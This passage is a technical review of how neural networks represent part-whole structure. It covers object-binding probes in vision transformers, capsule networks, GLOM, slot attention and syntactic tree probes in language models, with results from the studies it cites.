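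The leading models nonetheless do much better than a BagNet, which couldn't follow an arrow across an image at all. Their remaining errors are often imprecise answers. In 40% of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The models are also improving quickly, as the gains from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 show. There is much less evidence that newer training has led models to divide objects into parts as people do, because better answers about position don't show whether a model represents a hammer as a handle and a head.

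## How networks assign parts to the right object

Assignment is especially hard when the objects look alike. If a photograph shows two identical red cars, one partly in front of the other, a network that detects all four wheels still has to work out which car each wheel belongs to. Colour and shape don't help, and distance can mislead, because the rear wheel of one car may be closer to the other car's front wheel than to the front wheel of its own car. Cognitive scientists call grouping features into objects "binding". It can fail in people too, as in Balint's syndrome, a neurological condition in which patients still perceive features but have trouble combining them into objects.

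### A signal for patches of the same object

A vision transformer has a vector for each patch but no separate place to store "the car on the left". If it records which patches belong together, the record must lie in how the patches' vectors relate to one another. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a record in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They trained probes to judge whether two patches show the same object, using photographs in which people had outlined each object. Their main model was DINOv2-Large.

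Their best probe is quadratic, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors together. If *x* and *y* are the vectors of two patches, it computes:

*p*(same object) = σ((*W*₁*x*) · (*W*₂*y*) + *b*)

The learned matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ extract the relevant information from each vector. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. *W*₂ is a copy of *W*₁ with the signs of some rows reversed, so swapping the two patches doesn't change the result.

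To see why the multiplication matters, suppose one number in each vector is +1 for patches of car A and −1 for patches of car B. The product of two patches' numbers is +1 if they belong to the same car and −1 if they belong to different cars. A linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, which would give 2 for two patches of car A, −2 for two patches of car B, and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold separates "same" from "different". In the experiments, the linear probe did much worse than the quadratic one. Attention also multiplies pairs of vectors, so later layers could use information stored in this form.

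Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A single threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors raises accuracy to 77.2%, and the quadratic probe reaches 90.2%. A probe that first identified the kind of object in each patch and then compared the kinds did worse than the quadratic probe, so the vectors encode more about objects than their kind.

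Li and colleagues also compared four vision transformers of the same size:

| Model | Training | Best accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Unlabelled images | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Labelled images | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3 | 0.13 |

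The masked autoencoder scores only 3.7 points above the baseline, which suggests that a vision transformer architecture is not enough to produce a strong same-object signal. This result is also a rough control for the probe, which evidently can't solve the task from just any set of activations.

### What happens to identical cars

The probe was most accurate at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large's 24 layers, but its average accuracy doesn't show a change in what the layers encode. Li and colleagues made a test image containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe got better at grouping each object's patches up to the middle layers. After that, it increasingly treated the two identical cars as one object, and by the last layer it gave many pairs of patches from different cars a score near 1. This confusion has little effect on overall accuracy because identical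 objects are rare in photographs.

Li and colleagues prove that without positional information, attention would give two identical patches the same output, because both would draw the same mixture of information from the rest of the image. They also found that each patch's coordinates became harder to decode in the later layers, with error rising markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network first uses position to keep objects apart and later discards it, which frees capacity for information about what the objects are.

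A network might represent which wheel belongs to which car in its middle layers but lose that information by the last layer. A test of the last layer alone would then miss it.

### Shuffling the signal

Li and colleagues first tested whether the network uses the signal by comparing it with attention in the next layer. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers, so patches that the probe groups together tend to exchange somewhat more information, but patches that are similar for other reasons might do so too.

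They then changed the signal itself at layer 18. In one experiment, they shuffled it among the patches of an image, so that a patch of one car might carry the signal from the other car or from the road. In the other, they used the human outlines to move each patch's signal towards the average for its object. After each change, they trained new classifiers to outline the objects from the network's final layer. The table shows the average overlap with the correct outlines, out of 100, first for kinds of object (all cars together) and then for individual objects:

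| Signal at layer 18 | Kinds of object | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 |

Shuffling the signal hurt the outlines of individual objects the most, as one would expect if the signal helps to tell objects apart. It also increased the error on DINOv2's own training task by about 9%, so the signal seems useful for that task. The gain from averaging is weaker evidence, because the averages were based on the correct outlines, which gave the network part of the answer.

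Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on these tasks. Their method depends on the probe cleanly separating the same-object signal from everything else in a patch's vector. If it doesn't, the shuffling also scrambled information about colour or category, which could explain some of the drop in performance. Shuffling an unrelated signal of the same size would have helped to measure this effect, but they don't report doing so.

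### How the signal fades with distance

Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often the probe groups two patches of the same object when they are a given distance *d* apart. The results fit this curve well:

*P*(same) = *a* × exp(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

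The first term shrinks to 37% of its previous value with every *λ* patches of extra distance, so the curve levels off at the constant *c*. For DINOv3 on COCO, a standard photo dataset, *λ* was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. CLIP showed a similar pattern, while the masked autoencoder had almost no same-object signal to measure.

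In a separate measurement, the probe correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs from objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% of pairs from objects covering 64 or more. Large objects contain more distant pairs, and size itself seems to matter little, because accuracy was nearly the same for large and small objects when the patches were equally far apart. Partial covering by another object also made almost no difference once Singal compared objects of similar size.

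Some loss with distance is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Singal considers the floor more informative and links it to the object's category. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A simple similarity rule had a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so resemblance between the patches doesn't fully explain the problem. On COCO, the gap reached 27.8 points for objects covering fewer than 24 patches. The evidence linking the floor to the class effect is weaker. They tended to rise and fall together across layers, but Singal checked only four layers in each of two models and calls the pattern illustrative.

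Both weaknesses affect the two cars. The signal is less reliable between a car's front and rear wheels if they are far apart, and more likely to confuse wheels of different cars because the cars belong to the same class. The probe can succeed in such cases, as in an image from Li and colleagues where it separates overlapping deer and joins disconnected regions of a single deer. But Singal's averages suggest it succeeds less dependably than the 90.2% figure implies.

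### Why grouping does not produce levels

Singal also tested pairs with one patch on a labelled part, such as a mug's handle, and the other on the whole mug. The probe grouped the handle with the mug as often as it grouped two patches of the mug, and far more often than it grouped patches of unrelated objects. Singal gives no figures for this comparison, but the result suggests that the signal links a part to its whole.

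Keeping them together is necessary for assignment but doesn't create a hierarchy. A part-whole hierarchy for the two cars would have to answer at least two questions about each pair of patches:

| Pair of patches | Same wheel? | Same car? | Ideal same-object signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rim and tyre of one wheel | Yes | Yes | High |
| Wheel and window of one car | No | Yes | High |
| Wheels of different cars | No | No | Low |

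The signal is the same in the first two rows, so it can't show that the rim and tyre form a wheel within the car. A graded signal could show this if it were strongest between parts of the same wheel, weaker between other parts of the same car, and weakest between parts of different cars. The measured signal is graded, but it varies mostly with distance, so a rim and a tyre might score higher than a wheel and a window just because they are closer together.

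The signal also has no direction. Two patches belong to the same object in either order, but a wheel is part of a car and not the reverse. The probes ignore the order of the patches, so they couldn't detect direction even if the network represented it. They were also trained on outlines of whole objects. DINOv2 might have a separate signal for patches of the same part, but finding it would require a probe trained on part labels, with patch pairs matched for distance.

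### Capsules and voting

Some designers have built assignment into the network instead of hoping that it will emerge. A capsule is a group of neurons reserved for one type of part or object in one region of the image. Its activity describes the pose of that part, meaning its position, orientation and size. As Hinton describes the approach, parts that the network has already identified produce predictions, called votes, for the pose of the whole. A procedure called routing then uses the votes to connect parts to wholes:

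1. A learned matrix converts the pose of each part into a vote. The matrix encodes where the part normally sits within the whole, so it stays the same when the viewpoint changes.
2. The network looks for clusters of similar votes and activates a capsule for a whole where it finds one.
3. It gives more weight to the votes that fit a cluster and less to those that don't, then recalculates the clusters.
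4. After a few rounds, each part has a strong connection to one whole. The active capsules and their connections form the parse tree.

Suppose two cars face left in an image, with the wheels of each car 4 units apart and its centre halfway between them. A front wheel votes for a centre 2 units to its right, and a rear wheel votes for one 2 units to its left:

| Wheel | Position | Vote for the centre |
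|---|---|---|
| Front wheel of car A | 0 | 2 |
| Front wheel of car B | 3 | 5 |
| Rear wheel of car A | 4 | 2 |
| Rear wheel of car B | 7 | 5 |

The votes cluster at 2 and 5, which assigns all four wheels to the right cars. Grouping by distance would have paired the wheels at 3 and 4, which belong to different cars. In principle, capsules meet all five requirements, since one wheel capsule can vote for lorries as well as cars.

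A wheel on its own may not show whether it is a front or rear wheel. Hinton raises the same problem with a circle that represents an eye, because the position of the face depends on whether it is the left or right eye. Routing can change the weight of a vote but not the vote itself, so an ambiguous part can't revise its prediction after other parts provide context. The network also needs a capsule for every type of part in every region, and two cars centred in the same region would compete for one car capsule. Hinton, who helped invent capsules, acknowledges that they worked on small datasets only with considerable effort and didn't scale well to larger ones.

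### Testing a capsule network on a known tree

Researchers usually judged capsule networks by how well they classified images, which doesn't show whether the networks found the parts. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) introduces artificial images with known part-whole trees, in which lines form characters and characters form words. It tests finding the parts in an image separately from working out the wholes from the parts.

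CapsNet, a well-known capsule network from 2017, needed more examples than a small modern convolutional network to learn to classify images of single characters. New copies of both classifiers then learned from the internal activity of another convolutional network, trained to find the lines, instead of from the images. Both copies needed far fewer examples than the originals, and they performed about equally well. CapsNet's main difficulty was therefore finding parts in the pixels, the same problem that had held back image grammars. Even with the parts available, its routing gave it no clear advantage over the convolutional classifier.

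Another experiment tested assignment more directly by giving the network the exact positions of the lines from one to three characters, in random order. The network had to identify which character each line belonged to and that character's pose. The best method was a SetTransformer, which applies attention to an unordered collection of items. With at least two layers of attention, its error was less than a tenth of that of any alternative. A single layer did much worse, and doubling the network's width hardly helped. Levi and van der Wilk leave open what the second layer adds.

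Ordinary attention can therefore learn to assign parts to wholes if something else has already found the parts. But this task is much easier than assigning parts in a photograph, because the lines have exact coordinates, each character has at most four lines, and the test images come from the same generator as the training images.

### GLOM and islands of agreement

Hinton's proposed replacement for capsules, an imaginary system called GLOM, doesn't reserve neurons for particular types of part. Every location in the image has a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. For a location on a tyre, the levels might represent the tyre, the wheel, the car and the street. Hinton suggests about five levels. At each step, the new vector at a given level is a weighted average of four things:

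- a prediction from the level below, made by a bottom-up network
- a prediction from the level above, made by a top-down network
- the vector's own previous value
- an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns

In the last of these, similar vectors count for more. The weight that location *x* gives to location *y* is:

*w*ₓᵧ = exp(*β* *L*ₓ · *L*ᵧ) / Σ_z exp(*β* *L*ₓ · *L*_z)

Here *L*ₓ is the vector at location *x*, and the sum covers every location *z* that *x* attends to. The constant *β* controls how strongly the average favours similar vectors. If two neighbours have dot products of 3 and 1 with the vector at *x*, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 when *β* is 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 when *β* is 2. Repeated averaging should make similar neighbours nearly identical while keeping different ones distinct, which creates Hinton's islands of matching vectors.

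With this design, one could answer the questions that a single same-object signal leaves open. A rim and a tyre would have matching vectors at both the wheel level and the car level, while a wheel and a window would match only at the car level. The car-level vector also includes the car's pose relative to the camera, so two identical cars in different places would have different vectors. GLOM would therefore have to preserve the position information that DINOv2 seems to discard in its later layers.

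GLOM also lets votes change. A prediction for the face from an ambiguous circle can start out vague and become more precise as the surrounding vectors settle. The top-down network can use the same face vector to predict a nose at one location and a mouth at another.

Hinton proposes training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with an extra reward when the predictions from the levels above and below agree with the resulting vector. This reward could make all the vectors alike, in which case they would agree perfectly but carry no information about the part-whole tree.

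### A recent attempt to build GLOM

In *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, Modi and Rawat (2026) describe a system based on these ideas. They aim to keep a constant angle between the vector of a part and the vector of its whole, which they call a canonical lock. If the two vectors become identical, the network can no longer distinguish the levels.

An encoder first produces a vector for every location and level. The system then adjusts neighbouring levels as follows:

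1. The vector for a part moves towards similar vectors nearby.
2. A bottom-up network converts it into a prediction for the whole.
3. The system combines this prediction with the current vector for the whole and with the vectors of nearby wholes.
4. A top-down network predicts the part from the updated whole, and training reduces its error.
5. The vector for the part moves a small step towards this prediction.

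Each part location makes its own copy of the vector for the whole, so the system needs no routing. If the copies at two locations are similar, the locations belong to the same whole. Modi and Rawat argue that this avoids a weakness of capsules, which have to learn a separate connection decision for every combination of part and whole.

Their demonstration uses photographs of faces and a hierarchy of five levels. A patch on the left eyebrow belongs to "left eyebrow" at the lowest level, "eyebrows" at the next, then "upper face", and finally "face" at the top two levels. They report accuracy for only one face, where it ranged from 90.0% to 98.2% depending on the level. They leave their quantitative results to a later paper.

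Modi and Rawat wrote the five-level tree themselves and trained a classifier for each level on that level's labels, so the demonstration doesn't show a network discovering a hierarchy. The tree is also the same for every face, whereas GLOM was meant to handle a different tree for each image. And because the labels name kinds of part, patches from two overlapping faces would both have the label "face", with nothing to identify which face each patch belongs to. The vectors themselves would have to distinguish the two faces, and the reported accuracies don't measure whether they do.

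### Writing out the tree of a Chinese character

Chinese characters offer a test in which the tree changes from one example to the next. A character consists of components, which consist of smaller components or individual strokes. *Learning Part-whole Hierarchies from the Sequence of Handwriting* (Li, Schlangen and Klakow, 2024) introduces CChar, a dataset built from 6,840 characters, with trees up to six levels deep. For each character, a network receives a series of pictures of it being written, with the current stroke in red, and must output the tree. The digits 1 to 5 represent the five types of stroke, and brackets group the strokes into components. The correct output for 仁, which has two components of two strokes each, is [[32][11]].

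The researchers used a convolutional network to recognise the strokes, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then trained three standard sequence models to produce the answers. None had any special design for part-whole structure, and the test used characters that were not in the training set. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short runs of symbols the output shares with the correct answer:

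| Model | Strokes only | Strokes and brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 79.8 |
| Transformer | 92.5 | 92.4 |

The GRU and LSTM, which read the pictures one at a time and carry forward a summary, did much worse when they had to add brackets. The transformer, which can attend to the whole series at once, did about equally well on both tasks. It also did better on deeper trees, while the other two models did worse.

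A model can get a high BLEU score and still make serious mistakes in the tree, because one misplaced bracket changes which strokes belong together. Li, Schlangen and Klakow therefore also counted how many of the smallest components each model got exactly right. If the correct answer is [[23][[1][252]]] and a model writes [[252][132]], it has found only one of the three, [252]. The models scored so low on this measure that the researchers concluded the models lack robust compositional reasoning.

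CChar tests whether a network can learn to write down trees when its training data includes them, not whether it develops a hierarchy unprompted. The model also receives the pictures in writing order, so it could learn which strokes commonly follow one another without using their positions. The characters 八, 人 and 入 consist of the same two types of stroke in different arrangements, and the strings of stroke numbers don't distinguish them.

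### Slots for objects and their parts

Slot attention divides an image into objects without labels. A small, fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for the image's patches, so that each slot comes to represent one group of patches. Most versions produce only one level of slots. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of adding a second level. The top-down model divides an image into seven objects and then divides each object into four parts. The bottom-up model finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects.

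Both models learned by reconstructing the patch vectors of DINOv2-Small from their slots. The researchers then fixed the slots and trained a language model to use them for writing captions and answering questions about images. Higher is better for both scores:

| Input to the language model | Caption score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original patch vectors | 104.1 | 49.3 |
| 7 slots, one level | 99.3 | 47.5 |
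| 35 slots, one level | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| Top-down, objects and parts | 99.9 | 48.4 |
| Top-down, parts only | 100.2 | 48.6 |
| Bottom-up, objects and parts | 97.2 | 47.5 |

The full top-down model answered about 1 percentage point more questions correctly than a model with seven ordinary slots. Most of this gain seems to come from having more slots, because a model with 35 slots on a single level came within about 0.3 points of the full model. Using the original patch vectors gave more correct answers than using any of the slots. The comparison isn't entirely even because patch vectors contain more detail, but the hierarchy didn't make up for the information lost in forming the slots.

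Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also compared the slots with human-drawn outlines of objects and parts. They counted a part as found if the overlap between its slot and its outline covered at least half of their combined area. The top-down model found 2.2% of the labelled parts and the bottom-up model found 1.7%. They could check whether a part had the right parent only if the model had also found the parent object, which left 0.7% of the labelled parts for the top-down model and 0.6% for the bottom-up model. Of these, the models assigned 96.2% and 97.7% to the right parent, respectively.

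For every 1,000 labelled parts, the top-down model therefore found about 22, and the researchers could check the parents of about seven, nearly all of which were right. The high accuracy is also less impressive because the top-down model creates each part slot from the patches of one object slot, which fixes the part's parent in advance. The bottom-up model has to choose a parent for each part, so its 97.7% is more informative, but this figure also covers very few parts.

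With a looser standard of a quarter, both models found about 10% of the parts. Researchers could then check the parents of nearly 6%, and about 92% of those assignments were correct. Under the stricter standard, the models also found only about 5% of the labelled objects. They divide each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which makes it hard to outline anything small.

The training task may be a more basic limitation. An object can be divided in many ways, and reconstructing the patch vectors doesn't favour the division that people would choose. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest adding language to the training, or video, where movement gives clues about which pieces belong together.

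## Phrase structure in language models

Sentences offer a clearer test of part-whole hierarchies than photographs. Text is already divided into words, so a language model doesn't have to find the smallest parts in raw pixels, and linguists agree on how to divide many sentences into phrases. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about one of the best-known tests, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The words "the store was out of food" are adjacent but don't form a phrase. "Who went to the store" is part of the phrase about the chef, so it is the chef who was out of food.

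Linguists draw such trees in two ways. A phrase-structure tree has a node for every phrase. A dependency tree has only words as nodes and links each word to its head, the word it depends on. "Chef" depends on "was", for example, and "store" is several links further down. In a dependency tree, a phrase is a word together with everything beneath it. Most tests of language models use dependency trees. A model that represents a dependency tree has information about which words go together, but it may lack a signal for the phrase as a whole.

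### The argument that networks lack structure

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks couldn't explain human thought because they lacked part-whole structure. Anyone who can understand "the cat chases the mouse" can also understand "the mouse chases the cat", a property they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule. But a network with one unit per thought, connected by learned associations, could just as easily have the first thought without the second. They accepted that someone could build a network with the right parts and rules, but thought it would merely implement a symbol system, and that the symbol system would be what explained systematicity.

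Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product, a method for storing structure in a vector. Each word has a vector *f*, and each grammatical role, such as subject or object, has a vector *r*. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a grid, and the sentence is the sum of these grids:

sentence = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ

Suppose "cat" is (1, 2), "mouse" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, and with a slash between the rows of each grid, the two sentences are:

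| Sentence | Grid for the subject | Grid for the object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chases the mouse | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 4, −2 / 3, 1 |
| The mouse chases the cat | 3, 3 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences. The sums in the table differ, and the words can still be recovered from them. For the first sentence, adding the numbers in each row and halving the results gives the subject, (1, 2), or "cat". The same steps work for any word in the subject role, so the scheme is systematic.

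One drawback is size, since word vectors of 1,000 numbers and role vectors of 20 already need a grid of 20,000, and phrases inside phrases need more. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a deeper objection in 1990, arguing that the network contains only the sum, so the vector for "cat" isn't really there and can't cause anything. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues add in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) that Smolensky showed what networks could do in principle but gave no evidence that they do it.

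### Reading a tree from distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole dependency trees in ELMo and in BERT, an early transformer that learned by filling in missing words. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors of two words in a sentence, their probe computes:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts the matrix *B* until *d* is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree. In the chef sentence, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away. A program then reconstructs a tree by joining all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance.

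The table shows the percentage of correct links in sentences from *The Wall Street Journal*, ignoring the direction of each link:

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before they include any context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

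BERT scores about 23 points higher than the control, the layer with random weights. The tree also occupies few dimensions, since accuracy stopped improving once *B* kept 64 to 128 of about 1,000.

Later tests showed that the probe relies partly on how close words are in the sentence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied it to BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "the cat quickly and silently walks", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the nearby noun "cat" tended to mislead the probe. For words ten levels deep in a tree, the probe did no better than raw distances between the model's vectors.

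The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probe doesn't just follow familiar sequences. But *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on sentences with English grammar but invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Diego-Simón and colleagues cite it as evidence that the probes' success doesn't carry over to such sentences. The two results are compatible because an invented word gives the model fewer clues than an unexpected real word, which is still recognisable as a noun or a verb.

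The results also depend on the choice of tree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which ELMo and BERT matched one annotation scheme better than another in most languages. More encouragingly, it also describes a single probe that recovered trees from a multilingual version of BERT in every language tested.

### The type and direction of a link

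Hewitt and Manning's distances can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in either sentence. In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore also used the direction from one word's vector to another's. They trained a "Polar Probe" to make links of the same type, such as verb to subject, point the same way, and links of different types point at right angles to each other. Reversing a link reverses its direction, so the direction shows which word is the head.

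With the Polar Probe, two links of the same type were more alike in direction than two links of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the distance probe and 80% for the model's unprocessed vectors. On a model with random weights, the Polar Probe scored 50%, which is chance. The probe got the link, direction and type all correct for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

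The best results for Llama-2-7B needed only 128 dimensions, so a representation of the tree can be smaller than the tensor product might suggest. The directions also stayed consistent when Diego-Simón and colleagues extended "The book fascinates my teacher" to "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause kept almost the same positions relative to one another, and the model represented a given type of link in much the same way inside and outside the added clause. This is evidence of reuse, though only for English and only for trees that the probe learned from human annotations.

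### Finding phrases without labelled trees

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, tested for phrases more directly. If a model builds "red apples" from its words before combining it with anything else, its vector for "red apples" should barely depend on the rest of the sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and add up the final vectors of the words in each possible phrase.
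2. Run it again, but block attention from those words to anything outside the phrase, starting at a chosen layer.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.
4. Find the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance.

The tree score is the average total for random trees minus the total for the best tree. A high score means the model's computation resembles one tree much more than it resembles others.

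Murty and colleagues trained small transformers to translate sentences into logical formulas, carry out nested operations on lists, and convert questions about US geography into formal queries. Seven of the eight networks became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, their trees also moved closer to the correct ones.

The researchers then added noise to one word at a time. In six of the eight networks, a word's vector changed more when the noisy word was in the same phrase than when it was equally far away but outside the phrase. The difference was small for phrases taken from random trees. On the two tasks where the researchers compared tree scores with ordinary accuracy, tree scores were the better predictor of success on new combinations of words.

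The method depends partly on human trees, because Murty and colleagues chose the layer where blocking begins by comparing the results with correct parses. The training task is a more serious concern. When they trained five networks to fill in missing words, which is closer to how language models learn, none moved towards the correct trees. The datasets were small, so this doesn't show what happens with the much larger amounts of text used to train large models.

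### When a model learns the rule that follows the tree

English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main verb's "does" to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule would move the first "does" or "doesn't" in the sentence, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" If a network's training data contains only questions for which both rules give the same result, testing it on sentences like this one, where the rules differ, can show which rule it learned.

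Earlier studies had found that transformers nearly always learned the simpler rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained them for much longer, up to 300,000 steps, on this task and a similar one about verb endings. Accuracy on familiar types of sentence levelled off early, while accuracy on the new type kept rising. Average accuracy reached about 80% on datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20%.

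Networks of medium depth did best and had the highest tree scores, but even the networks that failed had trees close to the correct ones. A network can therefore contain a roughly correct tree without relying on it enough to apply the right rule.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the outcome to the training data. They also trained networks to copy statements, and varied what the statements contained. The important feature was centre-embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. Without centre-embedded statements, none of 50 training runs learned the rule that follows the tree. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most runs strongly favoured it. In such statements, the noun nearest the verb is often not its subject, so a network does better if it tracks the tree.

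With mixed data, some runs swung between the two rules throughout training, while the stable ones ended up scoring either 100% or 0% on the new sentences. When the data had few distinct tree shapes, networks memorised them instead of learning either rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) also found that networks trained on low-diversity data did not generalise hierarchically, however many layers they had.

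### Changing the tree inside the model

Probes don't show whether a model uses the tree they find, but an ambiguous sentence allows a causal test. In "I knew the boy and the girl ___ late", the missing word is "were" if "the boy and the girl" form one phrase, and "was" if "the girl" starts a new clause. An experimenter can change the model's activity until a probe finds the tree in which "the girl" starts a new clause, then check whether "was" becomes more likely. Tucker and colleagues used interventions of this kind in 2021 to show that some syntactic features affect a model's output. This is evidence that structure encoded in a vector can have effects of its own, which begins to answer Fodor and McLaughlin.

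Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added a component that supplies parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Probes then recovered trees more accurately, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and the models did better on grammar tests. The added component could have caused both improvements without either causing the other. The original models might also process grammar differently from the modified ones.

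### Predicting text with the wrong tree

A model can benefit from combining words in a hierarchy even if its tree isn't the one a linguist would draw. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built language models called tree-grams, which predict the next token from the previous *n* − 1 tokens by merging neighbouring vectors, level by level. They trained most of these models on 529 million tokens of simple stories.

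Tree-grams predicted about as well as the context allowed for contexts up to roughly *n* = 8. They were far better than models based on counting sequences, and better than shallow transformers of the same size. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better.

The shape of the tree hardly affected overall error, which was nearly the same for seven different shapes, including some that lean in opposite directions. When Das and colleagues let a model select among 36,720 shapes, it concentrated on a small number of them, but which ones depended on the random starting weights. They explicitly avoid drawing linguistic conclusions from these selections. Good prediction over short stretches of text is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right phrases. The tree might matter more over long distances, such as between a subject and a faraway verb, but the tree-grams fell behind there.

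### Stored phrases and composed ones

A model could build the meaning of a phrase from its words or store the phrase whole. Handling English requires both, because "spill the milk" means what its words suggest, while "spill the beans" usually doesn't. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) noted in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* that little was known about how transformers represent even compound words.

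Language models can't work only by storing sequences from their training text. The tree-grams' vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 4.5 quadrillion four-token sequences, millions of times more than the training text could contain, so models that count sequences do badly on longer contexts. The networks that learned to form questions correctly also had to handle sentence structures they had never seen in that task, which stored examples wouldn't cover.

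There is also some evidence that models do something closer to storing phrases than composing them. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the distance probe recovers each of 42 types of grammatical link. It tested five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Fixed multiword expressions were among the easiest to recover. Links between two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest, even though they were about as common as some links that the probe recovered well.

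Part of the reason is distance, but the variety of words that can act as the head also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety in a way that counts similar words as less varied:

*H* = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ Σᵧ *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often word *x* is the head, and *Z* is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally frequent heads give *H* = 1 if their similarity is 0, and about 0.15 if it is 0.8. After accounting for distance, BERT-base's accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower for each increase of 1 in *H*. Variety and the average and spread of the distances together explained about 74% of the differences in accuracy between types of link.

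If the model represented "verb and its object" in a fully abstract way, the particular verbs shouldn't matter this much. Vigneaux and colleagues also studied a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. Some of the links that had been easiest to recover became harder to recover, which suggests that ordinary models may learn them as fixed sequences. The pattern could partly reflect a limitation of the probe, which has to fit all the links with one matrix. Models probably rely more on storage for short, fixed expressions and more on composition for longer phrases.

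### The five requirements in language

| Requirement | Evidence in language models | Compared with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Part coding | Each word has its own vector, and small models have phrase vectors that depend little on context | Clearer for words, less so for phrases |
| Construction | Tree scores rise in training and predict success on new combinations | Somewhat clearer, but mostly in small models |
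| Reuse | The same type of link has a similar direction in different clauses | Clearer, though accuracy varies with the words |
| Arrangement | Probes and question tests distinguish who does what to whom | Much clearer |
| Assignment | Probes link individual words and show which is the head | Clearer, but unreliable over long distances |

Arrangement has the strongest support, probably because the training task requires it. A classifier can recognise a car from unordered patches, but a model that ignores word order can't reliably predict whether the next verb should be "was" or "were". Language models also have a substantial advantage in assignment. The links that the Polar Probe recovers have a direction, unlike the same-object signal in DINOv2, and can be used to rebuild a tree with many levels.

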